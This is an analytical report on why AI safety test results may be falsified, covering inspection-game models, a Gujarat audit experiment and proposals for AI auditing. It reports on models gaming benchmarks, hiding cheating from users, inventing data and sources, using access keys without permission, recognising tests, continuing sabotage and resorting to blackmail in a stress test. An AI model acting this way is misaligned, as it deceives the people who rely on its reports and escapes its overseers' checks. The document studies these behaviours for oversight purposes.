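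Compared with honesty, falsifying therefore gains the developer an average of

(1 − qs) × g − qs × b

which is the same as g − qs × (g + b). Honesty pays at least as well when this is zero or less, in other words when

qs ≥ g / (g + b)

If g is 100 and b is 900, in any unit of money, qs must be at least 100/1,000, or 0.1. An inspector whose checks always detect a false pass has to check one result in ten. If the checks work only half the time, the inspector has to check one in five. If they detect only 5% of false passes, checking every result is not enough, because a developer who falsifies still gains an average of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900, or 50.

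Heavy penalties seem to reduce the need to spend money on detection. Raising the penalty, b, to 9,900 cuts the required chance of detection to 1%. The economist Gary Becker made this argument about crime in 1968. As Dominic Spengler of the University of York summarises it, the best deterrent combines the largest possible penalty with the least possible effort at detection.

The model leaves out conscience. Many people would refuse to falsify a safety test no matter how much they stood to gain, so a developer may be honest even when the inequality does not hold.

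### Why heavier penalties may not reduce cheating

Becker takes the chance of detection as given. The political scientist George Tsebelis objected that inspectors also make choices. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), he compared taking an umbrella with speeding when the police may be on patrol. Taking an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, but the police may respond to how often people speed.

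Suppose each check costs the inspector 5, an undetected false pass costs it 50, and checks always work. If the inspector never checked, the developer would always falsify. The inspector would then check everything, the developer would become honest, and the inspector would stop spending money on checks that found nothing. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random and neither can do better by changing its own odds.

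The inspector will check some results and skip others only if both choices cost it the same. A check costs 5, and skipping one costs an average of 50 times the chance that the developer has falsified the result, so the two costs are equal when that chance is 10%. Similarly, the developer will falsify some results and report others honestly only if both choices are equally good for it, which happens when the inspector checks 10% of results, the threshold calculated earlier.

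If the penalty b rises from 900 to 9,900, the developer still falsifies 10% of the time, because the inspector's costs have not changed. But the inspector checks only a tenth as often, because a checking rate of 1% is now enough to make the developer indifferent between falsifying and reporting honestly. Halving the cost of a check would do more good, because it would cut the falsification rate to 5%.

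In *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries*, Tsebelis (1991) applied the same reasoning to companies. He criticised earlier research for concluding that higher fines improve compliance without modelling what the regulator wants.

His result depends on the details of the game. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that it holds in some cases but not in others. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter*, rebuilt the game with payoffs based on empirical studies and found that harsher punishment may affect offending. The example above also has an exception. When checks detect only 5% of false passes and the penalty b is 900, the developer falsifies every time, whatever the inspector does. Raising b above 1,900 could reduce cheating, because frequent checks could then deter the developer.

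*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game built into the training of AI models. One model wrote code and another decided whether to flag it as wrong. In the paper's equations, as Tsebelis described, the first model's rate of bad answers at the mixed equilibrium depends on the auditor's rewards and costs, not on the first model's penalty. Because fixed rewards gave no stable balance, the researchers had a program keep adjusting the rewards for both models. This cut hallucinations on programming tests by up to 52%. The experiment used a small model, and the researchers could set every reward, which nobody can do for an AI company.

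### Committing to a rate of checks

An inspector can avoid Tsebelis's result by choosing a checking rate in advance and sticking to it. Von Stengel credits this idea to the mathematician Michael Maschler, who published it in 1966. Suppose the inspector announces that it will check 11% of results, chosen at random. With b at 900, the developer would lose an average of 10 by falsifying a result, so it stays honest. The inspector spends an average of 0.55 per result, compared with the 5 it lost in the mixed equilibrium through checks and missed frauds.

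Penalties become useful again under this arrangement. If b is 9,900, the inspector can commit to an inspection rate just above 1% and still deter all cheating.

A promise to inspect at an announced rate is hard to keep. If every developer is honest, the checks find nothing, and whoever controls the inspector's budget will be tempted to cut them. Developers who expect this will not believe the announcement. Von Stengel therefore describes an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose odds outsiders can verify. *Audit Games* (2013), which models a hospital checking whether staff misuse patient records, recommends a method that still works when employees know it. The auditor can reveal how often it checks records but must still keep secret which ones it will check.

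Commitment can also fail if the inspector has a fixed number of visits and the other side can count them. In von Stengel's version of the game, the inspected party obeys the rules while any visits remain and breaks them at every opportunity afterward. A contract for three audits a year would have this weakness if the third took place in September. Deciding at random, separately for each result, whether to check it avoids the problem because a check is always possible.

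*Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, a 2012 paper, adds that an enforcer may do better by waiting to see how much cheating there is and then adjusting its effort than by committing to a level of effort in advance. Which is better depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

The quality of checks matters as well as their number. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control inspected. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. With a 32% chance of detection, honesty is the better strategy if b is at least 2.1 times g.

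The 69% figure assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault. That is reasonable for a control the auditor happened to skip, but not for a deception that defeats the audit method. Volkswagen's cars, for example, would have passed the official emissions test however many times it was repeated. A false safety result may also need to go undetected only until the model's release, and the second and third audits would then come too late.

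### The unknown numbers for AI

None of the four inputs has a reliable value for AI safety tests.

| Input | What affects it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| g, the gain from an undetected false pass | Earlier release, a higher company valuation, avoiding the cost of safeguards | Size unknown outside the company |
| b, the loss after detection | Fines, lawsuits, lost customers and staff | A few settlements over other claims about AI, but no proven fraud in a dangerous-capability test |
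| q, the chance of a check | Access, cost and the supply of evaluators | No complete count of tests or checks |
| s, the chance that a check detects a false pass | The kind of falsification and the records available | Unknown, though researchers could estimate it by planting false results |

A race to release models would raise g. If a rival is about to launch a similar product, a developer could lose its lead when a failed test delays release by two months. Investors may also value the company according to how soon it can sell its next model. A developer that suspects its rivals of falsifying results has another reason to do the same, since reporting honestly would put it at a disadvantage.

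Safety thresholds create a more specific incentive to falsify results. Suppose a developer has promised to add expensive security measures to any model that scores 50% or more on a test of bioweapons knowledge. Lowering a score from 30% to 27% gains the developer nothing, but lowering it from 51% to 48% saves the full cost of those measures. The temptation is therefore greatest just above the threshold, where a small and easily excused change in method is enough to bring the score below it.

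Penalties in comparable cases vary widely. Cruise paid a total of $2 million over its false crash report, while Volkswagen's criminal penalty was $2.8 billion. If an undetected false pass were worth $100 million and a detected one led only to a $2 million penalty, the chance of detection would have to be at least 98% to make falsification unprofitable. With a $2.8 billion penalty, about 3.4% would be enough. Neither percentage is an estimate for an AI developer, which would also lose customers and face whatever legal penalties applied to it.

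The employee who alters a result may have different incentives from the company. An engineer or manager could receive a bonus for a successful launch and leave before anyone detects the fraud, while the company pays the fine. But an employee might go to prison and doesn't share in most of the company's gain. A penalty large enough to deter the company may therefore be too weak, or stronger than necessary, to deter the employee.

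The most worrying possibility is that checks rarely detect falsification, because neither frequent checks nor moderate penalties make up for that. Bier and Lin (2013) point out that in technically sophisticated industries, companies may do the risk analysis themselves and know more about their own safety than the regulator does.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Hiring an outside auditor does not solve the problem if the auditor also gains from a false pass. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test this (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

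Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure pollutants in its air and water emissions. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates if they filed false reports.

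In practice, factories could shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost an estimated 40,000. At those prices, auditors probably skipped some of the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their auditors. The new system had four parts:

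- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks.

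The back-checks resemble the game's inspections at an announced rate, with the auditor in the developer's position. Auditors knew that 20% of readings would be repeated, but not which ones the colleges would choose. If a back-check always exposes a false reading, auditors are better off reporting honestly at that rate when they would lose at least four times as much from being caught as they would gain from an undetected false reading.

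To compare the two systems, Duflo and colleagues also sent the colleges to a sample of factories under the old system near the end of the second year. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limits. The percentages for the new system are calculated from their regression results.

| | Factory chose and paid auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in the experiment | 240 | 233 |
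| Within limits according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Within limits according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Auditors' overstatement | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced this by about 80%.

Under the old system, auditors put 73% of their readings for soot and other airborne particles between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19% of back-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Auditors seem to have often invented a number low enough to pass but not low enough to look odd. Under the new system, the share of audit readings just below the limit fell to 39%, still well above the 14% share among back-checks.

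An unusual number of AI test scores just below a safety threshold would be suspicious for the same reason. But Gujarat had hundreds of factories subject to the same limits, while frontier developers release far fewer models and test them in different ways, so such a pattern would be hard to establish.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. They reported fewer readings within the limits when they worked under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

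About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had evidence that the extreme readings were genuine. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, describes the effect as a 28% cut in emissions.

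The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%.

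### Credit for the whole package

The experiment shows that the four changes worked in combination, but not how much each contributed, because every factory in the new system got all four. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which proposes a system of independent AI audits, describes the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid the auditors. This credits central payment with an improvement that might have come mainly from the back-checks.

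The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution levels under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those under the old one. This suggests the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at factories under the old system, perhaps because they thought the colleges might check those too.

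Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depends on the others. If nobody checked their work, auditors could keep a higher fee and report the same numbers. With back-checks alone, auditors could still win customers by being known as lenient. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for real measurements. These are good arguments, but testing them would take a larger experiment with several versions of the package.

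Gujarat extended parts of the system across the state in 2015. Factories still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and software now assigns auditors at random, so factories can't use the money to choose an auditor or bargain over the result. The guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. J-PAL's case study doesn't report how accurate audits have been since the change. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might fade, for example if auditors began to collude with the people checking their work.

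India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to TaxTMI. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. The environment ministry was still selecting an agency to run the scheme at the end of December 2025, when it published a list of eligible bidders.

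### Whether the system would work for AI

AI auditing has a similar conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says payment should not depend on an audit's results, and recommends moving away from funding that makes auditors depend directly on the companies they audit. European rules for large online platforms still let the audited company appoint its auditor. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) questions whether a large accounting firm would readily publish a negative report on Meta or Google if it also audited that company's finances.

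Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it could use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that developers may select AI auditors from a narrow group, and that auditors may lack the capacity for rigorous tests. If only three evaluators could do the work, each would audit a given developer about every third time. An evaluator that hoped for other paid work or future access would still have reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Many of the experts also own shares in frontier AI companies, so an administrator would have to exclude some of them from certain audits.

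*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers a system in which a public body appoints private auditors. According to the paper, there would be fewer conflicts of interest but also delays that could limit the supply of audits, and auditors might get less access to evidence than a government agency would. Random assignment could add to the delays, because an evaluator who has just learned how one developer's systems work might have to start again with another's. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where getting to know a client is expensive.

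Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI, because they depend on two competent people getting similar answers when they measure the same thing. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and standard procedures. Two honest AI evaluators can get quite different scores from one model if they use different prompts, tools or graders. A gap between their results is therefore weaker evidence of fraud, and a bonus for matching the back-check could lead evaluators to copy the back-checker's method instead of looking for dangers that method misses.

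A narrower back-check could avoid some of this difficulty. A second evaluator could regrade a random 20% of the stored transcripts under the same written rules, or rerun those tasks with the same model version and settings. Either method would fairly test whether the first evaluator reported accurately, but not whether the original test was good enough to draw out the model's full ability.

The drop in factory pollution in Gujarat also depended on a regulator that could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Honest AI audits might not make models safer if no one acted on bad results.

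AI also differs from pollution in that a model may respond strategically to the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI before deciding whether to deploy it. Suppose the AI misbehaves with probability x at each opportunity, and the evaluator deploys it only if it behaves well in the test. If the AI cannot distinguish the test from real use, x is the same in both, and the chance that it passes and then misbehaves is (1 − x) × x, which is at most 25%. If it can tell them apart, it can behave perfectly in the test and misbehave every time afterwards, and an honest back-checker who repeated the test would record another pass.

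## Experiments on models that cheat, invent data or recognise the test

A safety score can be false even when the developer and the audit firm are honest. The model may reach the score through a shortcut, make up figures it could not find, or behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Most measurements of these behaviours date from 2026, and the rates vary widely between models and counting methods.

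### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) compares it to people lying about their birthday to get free cake at a restaurant. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that score well, so a model learns whatever the scoring rewards, including mistakes.

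*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a harmless example. OpenAI trained a model with a scoring system that happened to favour answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, and the habit spread to newer models trained on its answers.

Telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably help. MIRI reports a comparison in which reward hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original instructions and 95% of runs when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

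How cheating distorts a safety evaluation depends on what the test measures. It makes a model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is on a test of dangerous skills, but safer than it is on a test of good behaviour.

### Perfect scores without solving a task

Agent benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for models that use software tools over many steps. In April 2026 Hao Wang, a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues published the results of attacking eight of the best-known ones with a program designed to cheat. Without solving a single task, the program scored 100% on five benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, and about 98% and 73% on the other two, according to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. The researchers blamed poor isolation between the agents and the software that scores them.

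The team's paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), lists 219 flaws across ten benchmarks. The automated tool that found them can also repair some. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, repairs cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

This experiment shows that a near-perfect score can be meaningless, but it doesn't show that any published score was. A program built to cheat is a worst case, though ordinary models also find such flaws unprompted. Buntz cites earlier work by METR in which models hacked the scoring in every run of certain tasks where they could see how the scoring worked. Before releasing a benchmark, designers could at least check that an agent that does no work scores zero.

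### How often different models cheat

Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public tracker of AI risks on 1 December 2026 that includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%. The company's own announcement, Gray Swan (2026), gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for a slightly different list of leading models.

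With only 25 scenarios, small differences in cheating rates mean little. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has a rate of 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between first and fifth place, but not for a gap of 50 or 60 percentage points.

Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it also does private testing for AI developers. It built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's open-weight models were among the worst reward hackers, which is mild evidence that the partnership did not bias the results in Nvidia's favour.

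The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in the records of its ordinary cybersecurity tests. In these tests, models must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while following rules about how they get it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI thinks how developers train a model has a large influence.

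In one test, AISI made a configuration error that left the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident also faced impossible tasks. Such tasks may be a good way to provoke cheating, and testers sometimes set them by accident.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is a poor check. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI therefore has people read transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results, but it can't rule out cheating that its reviewers missed.

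### One model, three estimates

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one case the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended mostly on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

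| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. The horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so the scoring choice determines whether these tasks lie beyond the model's horizon, at it or within it.

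METR also had very little data on long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and that excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks.

METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure gives the model credit only for work it demonstrably did, but it can understate a dangerous skill, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate that skill, although the ability to get into a protected answer file is itself worrying.

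METR instead judged the model's abilities from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed the model below the lower "High" level.

METR was somewhat reassured because the model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI detected and shared other incidents, so METR expected the company to notice something worse as well. It added that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these faults, because the models might have learned to hide them. By the same reasoning, a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides its cheating better.

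### Invented figures and a home-made source

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models and a policy for future disclosures, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that a model, given a basic request to find earnings figures, searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source the user wanted, which would be fabrication if a person did it.

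*OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes another model, which used code to answer a question about the sizes of lakes. The user wanted a source, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. The answer was correct, so a fact-checker who looked up the lakes would have found nothing wrong, and the cited file would have agreed with the answer. The checker would have had to find out who made the file, and when, to discover the problem.

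A third case arose during the development of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models working on long jobs write summaries to continue from later. Martin reports that some of Sol's summaries contained hidden instructions to conceal errors from users, invent missing data and cover up mismatches between versions of the source material. In a long evaluation, such an instruction could lead the model to carry a made-up number from one stage to the next, and the final report might give no sign that this had happened.

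OpenAI warned that these individual cases did not show how often such incidents happen. It also chose which cases to publish. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of them to October 2025, so the public waited eleven months to hear of it. The new policy could still be valuable for safety results in particular, because it covers behaviour that "challenges a claim in a published safety assessment", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*. If OpenAI applies that rule strictly, it will have to publish evidence against its own system cards.

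Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a wiki site and used it to swap tips on cheating in the evaluations they were undergoing. Sharing tips in this way undermines both the scores and the usual margin of error, which assumes that each run is independent. A thousand runs that use the same trick may give testers little more information than a single run.

### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may lead the model to behave better than usual, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

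The example of the model that refuses 940 of 1,000 harmful requests shows how much this could distort a score. Suppose the model recognises 800 as tests and refuses 99% of those, or 792. It takes the other 200 for real requests and refuses 74%, or 148. The total is 940, so the developer honestly reports 94%, but the model refuses only 74% in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

Those percentages are invented and should not be read as an estimate. To make a real estimate, researchers would need to know whether a model can recognise a test, whether it does so unprompted, and whether its behaviour changes as a result. The evidence is strongest on the first question. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found that all the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from records of real use when asked to. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the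 evaluation environment without being asked. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a lower limit on how often it notices.

Changes in behaviour are harder to establish, because researchers have to compare how a model behaves in the test with how it behaves in what it takes for real work. OpenAI came closer to this with GPT-6 Astra, using a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Tasks taken from real work should look less like tests than invented tasks do, but OpenAI still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

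### Papers written by AI agents

Developers increasingly use models to do research, which may include running safety tests and writing up the results. A benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, described in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how far such reports can be trusted. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their papers. Nine AI agents then each attempted every project, running the experiments and writing a paper.

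An AI judge graded each of the 135 papers four times against a list of integrity requirements, such as that every number must match an entry in the logs. A paper met a requirement if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. The agents knew the requirements in advance, had no time limit, and could review and improve their work in up to five further rounds. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed at least one integrity requirement.

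| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity item (of 15) | Papers that passed at least 90% of items (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 |

The most common fault, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 contained claims of work the agent had never completed. The listed fault closest to outright invention, presenting numbers typed directly into the code as if the program had calculated them, appeared in only two papers.

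Some of the faults were checking errors, so these figures don't show that 114 papers were fraudulent. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four of its planned experiments out of its schedule. It then built a completion checker from the schedule instead of the plan, and the checker reported that all 41 runs had finished. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 projects and found that in 58 of them the agent had accepted its own checks too readily. A developer who relied on the finished report would have been misled whether the fault was fraud or error.

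One weakness of the grading is that the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the best results, and a model may be lenient toward work like its own. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a follow-up on misattributed numbers in the same papers, reports that the judge had to justify each grade in writing and point to evidence. Lee and colleagues have made the data public, so outsiders can check those grades. Nobody has graded papers by human scientists against the same lists, so the results can't show whether the agents are less reliable than people. The results do suggest that agents are improving, since the three with any passes include the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models tested.

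### Help with deliberate fraud

A dishonest person can also ask a model to invent results. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the founder of arXiv, tested 13 models with requests ranging from naive curiosity to open fraud. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. After a few simple follow-ups such as "can you tell me more", every model helped with at least some requests. Grok-4 at first resisted some of them, but in one case wrote a machine-learning paper with made-up benchmark scores.

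Claude models resisted best. That ranking needs independent confirmation, because Alemi works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the company's Claude Code designed and ran most of the experiment. Anthropic's own model also did better in the company's later test, which used a stricter measure. Claude Opus 4.6 produced usable fraudulent content about 1% of the time, compared with more than 30% for Grok-3.

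Models can make safety results easier to forge. A model can write in an afternoon the 1,000 believable conversations needed to support 1,000 invented refusals, so a reviewer has less reason to trust transcripts that come without matching server logs.

### Sabotage of safety research

A model that does safety research could also sabotage it. AISI tested four Claude models for this, including early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 that Anthropic supplied before release. It placed them in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company, and had AI graders and people look for sabotage. They found no case in which a model started sabotaging the research.

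Zero cases in 297 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, if each scenario counts as an independent trial. That limit applies only to scenarios like the ones AISI invented, which the models could distinguish from real use.

In a second test, AISI gave each model the record of a job in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why. Forkast reports that AISI found undisclosed reasoning about sabotage in 76% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol continued the sabotage.

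The second test is weaker evidence about everyday risk, because a model may rarely take over work in which sabotage has already begun. But this could happen when several models share a job, and a good research assistant would report the sabotage.

### Whether "deception" is the right word

AISI calls rule-breaking in its tests "cheating" but says the word need not imply an intention to deceive. That caution makes sense for much of the evidence. When models admitted to an action that broke the rules, they often described it as allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. Claude Fable 5's faulty checker also looks like a mistake.

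"Deception" suits a narrower set of cases, in which a model has the correct information but gives the user a false account. The word needn't imply that the model has feelings or guilt. Sol's written instructions to itself to hide errors fit this description. Forkast reports that AISI also found Sol often left its cheating out of summaries for users while calling it cheating in its own reasoning, which fits too. The invented earnings figures probably fit as well, since the model had just failed to obtain the real ones.

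Critics object that testers can restrict a scenario so much that a harmful act becomes the obvious choice. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes this dispute over a study in which models resorted to blackmail. Lynch, one of the researchers, conceded that they had removed other options until the harmful one looked best, but said the models could still have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the team had been very open that this was a stress test, not normal use. The objection is weaker for the OpenAI cases, where nobody seems to have been trying to provoke a false answer.

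Whether we call a false result a mistake or concealment matters in practice, because better checks can catch a mistake, but a model that hides its actions may adapt to the checks. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning about misbehaviour did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent.

### Who is answerable for an unchecked result

The developer should be responsible for a false number in its system card, just as a laboratory is responsible for faulty scales. It chooses the model, the test and the grader, and it publishes the card, whereas a model can't pay a fine, lose its job or publish a correction. The developer is still responsible if another company made the grading model or the benchmark.

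A team can be responsible for a false score without having committed misconduct. If it read a sensible sample of transcripts and found nothing wrong before publishing, it made an honest mistake. But publishing without looking at 40 successful runs that a monitor flagged as possible cheating is reckless.

It is hard to judge whether a team was reckless if it never checked its results for problems. The team could argue that it wasn't, because nobody had told it of any problem with the test. That defence is much weaker now that AISI has found cheating in every model it checked and OpenAI has described its own models inventing data. A developer that knows this and publishes an unchecked score should at least say that nobody checked it, because readers may otherwise assume that someone did.

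Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so developers can often check whether cheating inflated a score by reading only the successful runs. If a model succeeds in 60 out of 1,000 runs of a hacking test, cheating can have inflated the score only in those 60, and a person can read them all. This shortcut would miss a model that failed on purpose, so someone should also read a sample of the failures.

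A developer remains responsible for safety testing even when it brings in an outside evaluator. OpenAI had a legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

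## Re-tests and replications: what happens when outsiders run the test again

An outsider who doubts a published result can run the test again. This rarely happens with safety evaluations, but in the summer of 2026 several groups used AI agents to re-run experiments from machine-learning papers in bulk. Most of the papers did not fully reproduce. Missing files, broken software and differences in set-up caused many of the failures, so a failed replication is only weak evidence of dishonesty.

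### The top papers at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 23,918 papers in 2026 and chose 168 of them, about 0.7%, for talks. SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168. Its system downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper's claims, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

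Only 104 of the papers had public code. SAI completed 105 full re-runs and reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, but more than 80% in only 8. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same counts out of 92 papers, each with at least five claims that SAI could check. The discrepancy hardly matters, since the 8 papers are 7.6% of 105 or 8.7% of 92.

程 goes too far in describing the other 58 of the 92 papers as impossible to reproduce, because this treats 40% as a pass mark and ignores the reasons for failure. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. When SAI left out experiments that it had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%, so unfinished re-runs explain a good part of the shortfall.

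The other common problems were code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions, broken software dependencies, and results that differed from the paper's. Four papers relied on models that their owners had since taken offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments.

Two cases look worse. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of the base model's parameters, the numbers that a model learns. The released version had trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another paper included a table of reliability scores from an AI judge, but its public code contained neither the judge nor any program to produce the table. The researchers may have uploaded the wrong files. SAI's re-runs cannot settle whether they did, but the researchers' original logs would help.

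Re-testing is also expensive. SAI estimated that a complete re-run at Google Cloud's public prices would cost a median of about $8,900 per paper. Seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000 each to re-run, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million.

### Errors by the re-tester

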